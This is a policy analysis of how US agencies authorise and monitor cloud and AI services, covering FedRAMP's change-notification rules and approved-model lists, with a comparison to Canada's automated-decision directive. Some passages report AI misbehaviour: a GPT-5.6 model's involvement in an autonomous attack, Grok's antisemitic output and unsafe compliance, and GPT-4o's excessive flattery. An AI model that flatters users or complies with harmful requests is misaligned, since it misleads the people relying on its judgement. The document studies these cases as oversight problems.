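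Wider use should also have made the reviewers more cautious, since a flaw would expose more agencies. But that harm was uncertain, while a refusal would have immediately caused trouble for agencies that could complain.

There is a reasonable case for FedRAMP's decision to authorise GCC High with conditions. The team thought this was better than refusing because the government would keep some oversight. Agencies might have kept using GCC High after a refusal, as many did with other unauthorised services. The Justice Department also considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres. ProPublica's account does not link any breach to the missing diagrams.

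In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers based in China to service sensitive government systems, including GCC High. The department barred non-citizens from such work unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice in government systems.

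A rule against using a product until FedRAMP had finished its review would have prevented most of this pressure. It might also have kept Justice in its old data centres for almost five years, although Microsoft would have had more reason to produce the diagrams if it could not sell the product without them. A compromise would be to limit the number of users during a review. The benefits agency could likewise let 20 clerks try a new use while reviewers examine it, so that a refusal would inconvenience 20 people instead of the whole agency.

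### Who pays the assessor

Two firms had assessed GCC High before FedRAMP saw the package, and both worked for Microsoft. A firm that reports serious problems risks losing its client to a competitor.

FedRAMP knew about this conflict and encouraged assessors to tell its staff privately about concerns they did not want to put in a report. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos both did so in 2020, saying that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Because assessors could raise concerns privately, an agency that read only the official report would have got a more favourable picture than FedRAMP had.

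Kratos disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it stood by its recommendation, that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams, and that it "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. It regarded its conversations with FedRAMP as ordinary cooperation. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective plan. Kratos disagreed with the plan but gave some staff extra training. Coalfire declined to answer questions.

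GSA says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards, and that assessors should formally record any problem so that the supplier can fix it. This is the right procedure, but it relies on assessors being willing to upset the supplier, which is their client.

Bergin argued that FedRAMP decides which firms may act as assessors, so if it did not trust Kratos's answers, it should have raised that with Kratos. This is a fair point, because approved assessors save little effort if FedRAMP has to repeat their work.

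In 2019, 22 of the 23 agencies that answered GAO's question found the assessors' work useful, partly because it shortened the agencies' own reviews. But relying on a poor assessment would save just as much time, at least until something went wrong.

### Validating claims or supplying information

The argument over GCC High reflected a disagreement about what FedRAMP is for. The White House wrote in a July 2024 memo that FedRAMP had to be "an expert program", able to examine what suppliers claim about their security and confirm whether it is true. GSA later told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to make sure that agencies have enough information to decide.

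The narrower view has some logic because agencies hold different data, can tolerate different risks, and remain legally responsible for their own systems. If a central office declares a product secure, agencies may also stop thinking about the risks themselves. Waterman has argued that agencies should concentrate on how they use a service, which they know much better than FedRAMP does.

The objection is that many agencies cannot do their part because they often lack the staff for a thorough review. In practice, they may have to trust the supplier and the assessment firm it pays. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the 2024 memo, told ProPublica that after a security failure the public would not accept FedRAMP calling itself "just a paper-pusher". In a later article, ProPublica argued that the government had in effect returned to the situation before FedRAMP, when each agency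 had to vet products on its own.

FedRAMP did not fill even the narrower role very well with GCC High. The 2024 team found that the poor documentation would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions", which FedRAMP is supposed to make possible under that view. The cover report told agencies what was missing, but it asked each of them to get answers from Microsoft after FedRAMP had failed to get them for more than four years.

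FedRAMP has few resources for the more ambitious role. ProPublica reported that the Trump administration's cost-cutting had reduced the programme to about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff called it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA rejects that and says the programme now has stronger oversight. Better automation could let a small staff check more, but it would not have helped much with a supplier that did not provide the evidence.

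### A fast track for chatbots

FedRAMP first tried to speed up approval of AI services in 2024. Under the plan in GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), up to twelve generative AI services could move to the front of the queue but would still go through the normal process. Suppliers would provide model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations. The model cards had replaced an earlier idea of judging the services on set benchmarks. An agency cannot determine from a model card whether its own use is sound, but the card might help it recognize a bad one. FedRAMP removed the plan from its website in January 2025, citing an order from the new president.

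On August 12, 2025, the council of federal chief information officers urgently asked that conversational AI get priority, and a new fast track began six days later. It covers services "designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers", which describes how often people use a tool rather than what they use it for. A service must meet all five criteria listed in FedRAMP (2025).

| Criterion | What it mainly concerns |
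|---|---|
| Single sign-on, automatic management of user accounts, access according to a person's role, and live usage analytics | Security and administration |
| A guarantee that data stays separate, and that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves without permission | Security and privacy |
| Demand from at least five of the 24 large agencies, or a recommendation from the chief information officers' council | Demand |
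| Availability through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of government-wide contracts | Purchasing |
| Ability to meet the requirements of FedRAMP's new process within two months | Security and speed |

None of the criteria concerns accuracy, bias or the lawfulness of a use. They determine which services FedRAMP assesses first, not which ones pass, and it makes sense for a small office to start with the products that most agencies want. But the demand criterion also means agencies are already waiting for the result. With GCC High, the pressure to approve built up over several years. A fast-track review could face some of that pressure from the first day, especially if agencies have already been offered the service at a discount.

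Under the new process, FedRAMP 20x, suppliers use measurable and partly automated evidence to show that they meet a set of security goals, instead of mostly describing their controls in writing. GSA said that its pilot had cut the time from months to a few weeks. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) explains that 20x also removes the need for a sponsor. Suppliers had complained about that requirement for years, and without it no single agency's reputation is tied to the outcome as Justice's was. However, a service can now reach the Marketplace before any agency has considered it for a particular job.

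In December 2025, FedRAMP (2025) also announced that it would itself assess the first three AI services on the fast track, so their suppliers would not be choosing and paying their own assessors. FedRAMP had not acted as the assessor before. In a letter published with the announcement, Waterman told FedRAMP's board that OMB expected agencies to adopt such tools rapidly and that FedRAMP was "directly supporting them" with these authorisations. That goal gives FedRAMP a reason to want the services to pass, but it does not mean that FedRAMP lowered its standards. In the first 20x pilot, only 12 of 26 submissions had earned approval by September 2025, although more followed.

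Waterman promised that his assessors would meet with agency officials to go through the evidence. He left it to agencies to assess "their particular use cases".

### Which AI services have been approved

ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the fast track in early September 2025, and OpenAI planned to have it authorised at the low level by early November. A government shutdown took up much of that time. The Marketplace dates the product's certification to January 9, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, which lets agencies build the models into their own software, had reached the moderate level. The process took almost eight months, longer than the talk of "a few weeks" suggested but far shorter than the GCC High review.

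The move from low to moderate matters to an agency like the one in the example. The low level is for information whose loss would do limited harm, which probably excludes claimants' medical reports.

Until June 2026, 20x was only a pilot. FedRAMP then opened it widely under new rules (*Propelling Change*, 2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports the following status for the best-known AI suppliers as of early November.

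| Supplier and product | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Enterprise and API Platform | C (roughly moderate) | Full certification |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | C (roughly moderate) | Pilot certification |
| Google, Gemini for Government | B (roughly low) | Pilot certification |
| Anthropic | None yet under 20x | In process |

No service of any kind had yet reached Class D, the equivalent of high, through 20x. Nearly 100 products were in process.

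Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, called its certification a step in its commitment to giving public servants accurate AI. But the certification covers only security, so it is no evidence that the answers are accurate.

It is hard to tell how many agencies rely on these certifications. The Marketplace entry for ChatGPT shows one agency authorisation letter, while EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports three for Perplexity. Yet FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, though it admits it lacks the data to show this. Agencies may not be sending in their letters, as GAO found in 2019, or some may have started using the products without writing one. In either case, FedRAMP would struggle to tell every affected agency about a problem. The public also has less information, since FedRAMP (2026) stopped showing its reuse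 figures in July.

OpenAI's announcement suggests using its API to build case management tools and services for citizens, subject to each agency's policies and authorisation decisions. The benefits agency could therefore build its fraud ranking on a service with a Class C certification. Claimants' records would be safer there than in an unassessed product, but the ranking would still need its own review.

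The models available through the service have also changed since April. In August, OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the ChatGPT Enterprise offering that FedRAMP had already authorised (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*).

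## How new models and AI features enter a service already approved

Kelley reported that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to federal staff only weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack. A cautious agency might have wanted to examine that model before anyone used it. Whether an agency can do so depends largely on FedRAMP's rules for significant changes, which are those likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Suppliers used to need an agency's approval before making such a change. FedRAMP is now replacing that requirement with a duty to give notice, and for many changes the notice is due only after the supplier has finished.

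### Asking permission

In spring 2025, a supplier planning a significant change had to give the agency 30 days' notice and ask for approval, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* (2025). If the supplier didn't ask, the agency could suspend or revoke its authorisation.

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which the programme now keeps only for reference, sets out the older process in nine steps. The supplier first presented an analysis of the change's likely effects to the agency's authorising official, who accepts the security risk on the agency's behalf. Together they decided whether the change was routine. If it was not, the supplier wrote a formal request and an assessment firm planned how to test the change. The official had to approve both the request and the plan before the supplier could start making the change. Once the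 change was in place, the firm tested it and the official decided whether to accept the result. If not, the supplier had to fix the problem or restore the previous version.

The official therefore had two chances to stop a change. The guidance expressly covered AI, and it required a supplier to get approval to add a model to an approved AI service, even if the change didn't send federal data anywhere new.

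However, the official was judging security, so nobody would have compared the letters that the old and new models wrote to claimants. If the security office had passed on the news, the benefits agency's letters unit would have had a few weeks to run its own comparison.

### The notification rules as an algorithm

FedRAMP opened the new process to suppliers generally in February 2026. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that suppliers would "no longer be required to ask the government for permission" to improve their own services. The process was optional at first, and FedRAMP later included it in the rules it launched on June 24.

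Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the supplier works through these questions:

1. Is the change likely to affect security or privacy substantively? If not, the rules do not apply.
2. Would it move the whole service to a different certification class? If so, the service needs a new assessment, and notice is not enough.
3. Is it routine and recurring, like patching, tuning performance or releasing ordinary code improvements? If so, the supplier sends no formal notice.
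4. Is it transformative? Signs of this include a different risk profile, a major development project or extensive rewriting of the security documents. The supplier must give notice at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 business days before. It must report within 5 business days of finishing the change, and again within 5 business days of finishing its checks.
5. Is it none of these? Then it is adaptive, and the supplier must give notice within 10 business days after finishing.

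Each notice must explain why the supplier chose that category, what the change means for customers and how it may affect security. FedRAMP can ask the supplier for records of how it classified its changes. In an emergency, the supplier can make even a transformative change first and send the paperwork later.

Under the old process, the supplier and the official classified a change together. Draft guidance that FedRAMP published in May 2025 made the supplier "solely responsible" for classification, and the 2026 rules also leave it to the supplier. A supplier that classifies a transformative change as adaptive avoids at least six weeks of waiting. This may be an honest mistake, because the tests rely on words like "significant" and "extensive".

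Suppliers could opt in to the rules from July 4, 2026, and services seeking their first certification through the newer 20x process had to comply from that date. Services that already have a 20x certification must comply from January 1, 2027, with a grace period until their next independent assessment begins. New and existing services under Rev5, the older type of certification, must also comply from January 1, with a grace period until June 1. FedRAMP has amended the rules once since June, on October 13, only to add references to a catalogue of federal security controls.

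In December 2026, an agency could still be approving one supplier's changes while another supplier only notified it of changes. The agency can't insist on the older approval process, because since July agencies have had to let certified services follow FedRAMP's rules.

### Classifying changes to the letter-writing assistant

In FedRAMP's examples, adding models to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it does not expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a different way is a transformative change, for instance if the supplier brings in another company's service or trains a model on the data.

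Applied to the benefits agency's assistant, the rules would probably work out as follows.

| Change | Likely category | When the agency hears from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds a newer model in the same approved environment | Adaptive | Up to 10 business days after the change |
| The supplier rewrites the assistant's built-in instructions in a regular software release | Routine | No formal notice |
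| The supplier starts sending claimants' letters to another company's translation model | Transformative | At least 30 business days before |
| The supplier adds a feature that lets the assistant alter records | Transformative, though arguable | At least 30 business days before |
| Agency staff start using the assistant to rank claims for fraud checks | None, because the service is the same | Never |

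The first row matches what happened with GPT-5.6, assuming the models ran inside the environment FedRAMP had already authorised. At 300 letters a day, the benefits agency's clerks could send 3,000 letters written with a new model before the notice was due.

The second row is less certain. FedRAMP's examples of routine work include "normal fixes and improvements" in a regular development cycle, and a supplier could reasonably count a few reworded instructions as routine. Changing a few words can greatly alter an assistant's behaviour, but a security reviewer would see the same data going to the same servers.

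In the fourth row, the supplier might argue that its product could already connect to databases, so the feature only extends an existing capability. The agency would probably still want the longer notice.

FedRAMP's AI examples mostly sort risks by where data goes. This is sensible for security, and it catches the translation model, which would send personal information to a company the agency had never assessed. But it doesn't show whether a new model gets appeal deadlines right.

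### What an agency can do with a notice

An agency that dislikes a change has no veto over it under these rules. The rules for agencies that FedRAMP issued in June leave it with four main options:

- It can ask the supplier to explain the change. To demand further documents, however, the agency's head or a delegate must find a demonstrable need and tell FedRAMP.
- It can change its own settings, for example by keeping the old model or turning off a feature, if the product allows this.
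- It can formally raise its concerns with the supplier. If they are serious enough that it would probably withdraw its authorisation, it must also tell FedRAMP.
- It can withdraw its authorisation and stop using the service.

The first three depend to some extent on the supplier's cooperation or on how it built the product. The last is drastic if an agency's only concern is that it thinks a new model writes worse letters. It also gets harder once staff rely on a service, as the GCC High case showed.

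If FedRAMP has put a supplier on a corrective plan, it can make the supplier delay significant changes or submit them for approval in advance.

FedRAMP's rules for agencies say that agencies should read suppliers' regular reports on their services, but FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) says they must. FedRAMP's rules don't require the benefits agency's security office to pass reports or notices on to the letters unit.

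An agency could get more warning through its contract. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's AI clause is now available for new contracts. The June draft of that clause required 30 days' notice of a new model. The first draft of FedRAMP's change rules expressly left such agreements in force, but the 2026 version does not repeat this. A supplier might therefore argue that a demand for a model's test results goes beyond what FedRAMP lets agencies ask for. The agency could reply that FedRAMP's limit concerns extra security requirements, while it is asking whether the letters are accurate.

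### Why FedRAMP stopped requiring approval

FedRAMP gave its reasons in April 2025, when it published the first draft. It called the old process a "devastating bottleneck" that slowed government access to new technology and raised costs. The process also discouraged agencies from sponsoring services, because the sponsor then had to review the supplier's changes. It encouraged suppliers to run separate versions for government, because a supplier with a single product had to ask a federal official before improving it for commercial customers.

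FedRAMP also argued that no single agency should be able to block an improvement that other agencies could use. This argument is strong for shared software, because if 30 agencies use a service and one official takes four months to read a request, the other 29 wait too. Delay can also weaken security, but mainly when it holds up bigger improvements, since the old process already exempted routine patches.

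According to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, the White House's 2024 memo on FedRAMP also asked for a process that did not need advance government approval but still gave the government enough information to remain confident in a service. The first draft of the rules put more weight on providing that information than the final rules do.

| | Older process | April 2025 draft | 2026 rules |
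|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change | Supplier and agency official | Supplier | Supplier |
| Adaptive change | Agency approves first | Notice within 14 calendar days after | Notice within 10 business days after |
| Transformative change | Agency approves first | Outside assessor must agree first | Notice first; supplier should hire an assessor if a person needs to check something |
| Can an agency stay on the old version? | Yes, by refusing approval | Supplier should opt agencies out of transformative changes where possible | Depends on the supplier |

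The opt-out would have been particularly useful for AI because an agency could have kept the earlier version of the assistant while it tested a new feature. This would not have delayed anyone else, which addresses FedRAMP's objection to single-agency vetoes. Suppliers would have had to pay to run two versions and could not have done so forever. The draft also limited the opt-out to transformative changes, so it would not have covered most new models.

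FedRAMP argued that officials should stop redoing the work of engineers and assessors, who understand the technical decisions better. This argument is weaker for changes in a model's behaviour than for changes in engineering, because the agency knows better than the supplier whether a letter correctly explains a housing rule. The old process did not make good use of that knowledge either, since it relied on the agency's security official and not its caseworkers.

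### Approved-model lists and shared platforms

Most federal employees choose from a menu of approved AI tools and never see a supplier's notices. An approved-model list saves staff from asking permission each time, but the value of the approval depends on whether an entry refers to a product, a version or a configuration. A product, such as ChatGPT, runs on models that the supplier replaces from time to time. A version is one particular model. A configuration is a version together with its instructions, filters, settings and connections to other systems. Testers always examine a configuration, even if they don't record it.

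GSA launched its shared platform, USAi, in August 2025. GSA described it as an evaluation suite where agencies could compare models before deciding what to buy, and as a way to adopt AI at scale, with tools for chat, coding and summarising documents. USAi was free until GSA began charging agencies in September 2026, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) adds that GSA intends to handle all the acquisition and testing issues itself. Agencies that pay GSA for testing may well do less of their own.

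In FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained how the agency approves a model. GSA runs it through sets of evaluation questions and takes the results to a safety board. "We approve model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets," he said. A family, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4, is broader than a version. Approving by family saves work when suppliers release new models every few weeks, and related models often behave alike. But Whitman's description leaves open whether a later member of the family needs its own test.

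GSA's AI compliance plan shows how an agency can end up rating a tool instead of its individual uses. GSA puts use of the USAi chatbot in the first of its risk tiers. Most of the examples in that tier are modest, such as drafting documents and summarising meeting notes, but it also includes pilots in which chatbots answer the public's questions about federal programmes. An employee can correct a poor meeting summary, but a member of the public who gets a wrong answer about eligibility may never apply.

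The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, is larger, intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. Grok and ChatGPT arrived on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the Defense Department's highest security authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. Like a FedRAMP authorisation, this covers security, not the quality of the answers.

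| | Who decides | Reported checks | What the approval names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's Grok deal | GSA | Tests for bias, and attempts to reproduce earlier failures | Two models, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast |
| USAi | GSA, with a safety board | Evaluation questions, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | A family of models |
| GenAI.mil | Defense Department | Security clearance at Impact Level 5 | A product, such as ChatGPT Mil |

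None of these specifies a configuration. For example, the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists "auto, fast and expert" modes for Grok for Government. An agency that tested the assistant only in expert mode would not know how many mistakes it makes in fast mode, which a busy clerk might prefer. The Pentagon also announced that ChatGPT Mil would gain more features over time, so the listed product will change without a new entry.

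Staff can't conclude that a model missing from a list failed a safety review, because it may be missing for reasons unrelated to testing. Vincent reports that the Pentagon had planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but the company wanted contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were illegal.

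### Thirty days to the newest model

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, also called for the latest models to be available within 30 days of their public release. Suppliers' ability to meet this deadline is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and it creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

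The Pentagon considers falling behind dangerous too, and its memo states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Delay can also do harm outside the military, because a new model may fix errors that the old one makes every day, and those errors continue during a long review. But the 30-day target applies to all new models, including any that are worse at some of the department's work, and it leaves little time to identify them.

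Getting a product onto GenAI.mil has taken much longer. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It went live almost two months later than expected. If the department meets its target, each later model will take a month at most, compared with more than six months for the first version. This difference makes sense if the main risk is in the connection to military networks, which stays the same, but less sense if the main risk is in what the model does.

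The target would also be hard to meet alongside FedRAMP's notice period for transformative changes, which is 30 business days, or six weeks. The Pentagon has its own security levels, so the two rules don't necessarily conflict. A civilian agency that copied the target could meet it only if new models counted as adaptive changes, as FedRAMP's example allows.

### GSA's tests of Grok

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on the social media platform X. Somebody had apparently added a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI, which blamed an update to a code path, later removed the line. Neither explanation involves a new model, and the product name users saw stayed the same throughout.

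GSA was considering Grok at the time. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025) reports that GSA's AI safety team, with help from data scientists, then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias, tried to reproduce the reported failures and looked for their cause. The team passed the results to the office of GSA's chief data officer, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. GSA announced its 42-cent deal that September and said it was still monitoring the models.

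This was a more serious check than anything in the McKinsey files, and GSA did it before signing, but it left gaps. The deal also covers Grok 4 Fast, but the official who described the testing mentioned only Grok 3 and Grok 4. Testing a model also can't rule out a failure caused by instructions the supplier adds later. Whitman had said GSA could study Grok 3 through Microsoft's cloud, where the model would not necessarily come with the instructions used on X.

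Five months after the deal, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that a GSA team had sent senior officials a much less favourable assessment. The team had found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too willing to do harmful things when it ran without added safeguards. This need not contradict the earlier decision, since the guidelines may have required such safeguards, or the two teams may have tested different versions. But an agency that saw only the name "Grok" on a price list would not know how much the safeguards mattered.

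By then agencies could buy Grok through GSA's contracts but could not use it on USAi, largely because of safety concerns, according to the newspaper's sources. Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on its contracts. Officials had been told to put xAI's logo on USAi, so the site displayed the logo without offering the model.

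The newspaper's sources said the Pentagon's responsible AI team had also circulated memos warning about Grok's safety, and that the team's head, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Johnson did not confirm this when asked. A Pentagon spokesman said the department looked forward to deploying Grok "in the very near future". In March, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary whether the department had put Grok through the testing it usually requires for what it buys. Grok became available on GenAI.mil in August.

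These accounts come mostly from unnamed officials, and the government has not published GSA's tests. The accounts suggest that the testing worked fairly well, because GSA's staff identified a weakness and described the conditions in which it appeared. But the lists gave them no way to pass that finding on to buyers. A buyer would have learned much more from an entry reading "Grok 4, only with the following safeguards" than from a logo.

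### Three days of flattery

A product can change quickly under the same name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT without changing its name, GPT-4o, and the update made it excessively flattering and agreeable. Users noticed, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI later said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead with the release. OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed and had far more data than any customer, yet it missed a problem that users noticed within days.

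Suppose the same thing happened in a federal service in 2027. If the supplier treated the update as a regular improvement, it would send no formal notice. If it treated the update as adaptive, notice would be due ten business days after the update was finished. For a release on April 25, the deadline would be May 9, eleven days after OpenAI started reversing the change. An agency could therefore get a notice about a model it no longer had, after its staff had used it for several days.

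At the benefits agency, the harm might occur when a clerk asks the model whether the evidence supports refusing a claim and the model replies that the reasoning is excellent. Nothing in the resulting letter would look wrong, but the model would have weakened the clerk's own check, which the original approval relied on.

Advance notice would help only if the agency used it to test the new version. A test of spelling, deadlines and legal references would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, because those were not what had changed. An agency could add cases in which the right answer is to disagree with the clerk, and run the same cases on every new version. It could also ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available until testing is finished. Neither step is possible for unannounced changes, so the agency would also need to rerun the test at regular intervals.

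## Reviews attached to each use of AI

Regular testing can show that a new model flatters clerks, but not that the clerks have started using it to rank claims. A review of each use can catch that, regardless of the product or how the agency obtained it. Canada requires such reviews for automated government decisions, and the United States requires them for AI uses it considers high-impact. Some American cities also require their elected councils to approve new uses of surveillance tools. These reviews begin only when someone recognises a new use, which often doesn't happen with general-purpose assistants.

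### Which decisions Canada's directive covers

The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, took effect in April 2019. It covers systems that make or help to make administrative decisions, meaning those that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies whether a department built the system, bought it from a firm on the AI Source List or got it free.

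The directive can also apply to systems that don't use AI. It covers a simple set of rules that replaces an officer's judgement, for example by sorting applications by how complex they look, but not a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18 where the regulation sets that age. A system stays covered even if an officer makes the final decision.

About 97 federal institutions must comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, according to the Government of Canada. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces or the tax agency. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until someone significantly modifies them. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and security screening.

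The rule covers pilots as soon as their output contributes to decisions about real clients. This closes a gap seen in American cities, where a $5 pilot can avoid every check tied to price. Experiments on sample data remain exempt, so departments can find out whether a tool works before completing the paperwork.

A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask for an exception. Its chief information officer and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the project must both approve the request, which then goes to a government-wide review board.

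### From 106 answers to an impact level

The department works out how much review a system needs by answering the 106 questions in the algorithmic impact assessment. The Government of Canada sets out the arithmetic:

1. The answers about risk add up to a raw score of at most 169 points.
2. The answers about safeguards add up to a separate score of at most 77.
3. If the safeguards score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
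4. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level from I to IV.

Suppose the benefits agency's fraud ranking scores 95 points for risk, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the agency also scores 62 points for safeguards, just over the 80% line, the risk score falls to about 81 points, or 48% of the maximum, and the fraud ranking moves down to Level II. With 61 points for safeguards, it would stay at Level III.

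That one point matters because the levels carry quite different duties. The main ones in the April 2023 text were these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published description of the system | Notice, plus a published description of the system |
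| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In the example, the agency's promises about safeguards would remove both the requirement that a human make the final decision and the need for the department head's approval. Rewarding safeguards makes some sense, since a department that has already tested for bias and set up an appeal route presents less risk. But the department scores its own answers, and a team whose project scores 52% has an incentive to look for a few more points.

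A second weakness is that the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns nothing, but it can understate risks. The questions about the algorithm are worth up to 15 points, so a department whose supplier won't explain the model could score almost nine percentage points lower than one that knows the highest-risk answers apply.

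The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) later proposed tightening the lower levels, with public notice at Level I and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. A named senior official would then have to accept every system before it started. The Secretariat updated the directive in the summer of 2025, according to the *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body.

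### When a Canadian system changes

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system they built. They must publish the second version, then review, approve and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope of use changes. Adding the word "approve" was one of the 2024 proposals, and it means an official must put their name to the update.

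Departments choose their own review schedules. The government advises more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or are at Level III or IV.

This is a better re-review trigger than most in procurement or security because it is based on the system's purpose. It would apply if the benefits agency extended its fraud ranking from housing claims to disability claims, even if the software, the price and the servers stayed the same. It also applies when one department hands a system to another. In a study of federal AI described below, Das, Tessono and colleagues found that several departments had adopted or adapted one chatbot, CANChat. Each department would need its own assessment if its officers used the chatbot to help decide cases.

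The trigger works less well for a tool that starts outside the directive. The benefits agency's assistant would probably have had no assessment while it only drafted letters. When clerks began summarising case files with it, there was no assessment to update and no scheduled review, so someone had to notice that the directive now covered the tool.

### What is known about Canadian compliance

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, counted only five assessments published since April 2019. It suggested that the number was low because the directive covered only newer systems, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions might not have known about the directive or which systems it covered. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the rules.

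More assessments followed. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that by 2024 nearly half of the published ones concerned the immigration department. That department may automate more decisions than others, or it may be more conscientious about publishing. Deshaies told the forum that IT staff had often completed the early assessments and might lack the background to judge effects on people's rights. Quality improved when lawyers and specialists in the service took part.

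In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa, a law professor, observed that assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, "and some are". Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many systems should have been assessed, but in August 2025 Kara Beckles, a senior Treasury Board official, said that the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI uses (Global News, 2025). It is even harder to check whether assessments are kept up to date, because one that has gone three years without an update may describe a system that hasn't changed or one whose changes nobody reviewed.

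To address this, the 2024 review proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. This would make it harder for a department to skip assessing a system it knew was covered, but the Secretariat would still not learn about a system that a department wrongly thought was exempt.

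Canada has since published a list of federal AI systems, announced on November 28, 2025 in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Officials compiled the first version from existing sources and sent it to departments to verify, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2025). That was a quick way to begin, but it could easily have missed uses that had never been recorded.

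Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. Only 42 of the more than 200 federal government organisations appear. Government employees are the main users of 86% of the systems. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff are trained to interpret its output or recognise its mistakes.

A system used only by employees can still fall under the directive. One register entry describes a tool that picks out "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire temporary foreign workers. This resembles the government's example of a summary that the directive covers. The register fields that Das and colleagues list include the supplier, users and development status, but not the impact level or a link to an assessment. Scassa had recommended such links before the register launched. They would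 let anyone find systems that appear to support decisions but have no published assessment.

### High-impact uses in the United States

OMB's 2025 memo on the use of AI, known as M-25-21, covers fewer uses than the Canadian directive but asks a lot of those it covers. Its "principal basis" test for high-impact AI applies to decisions and actions with a significant effect in any of six areas:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
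- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes;
- access to critical government services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

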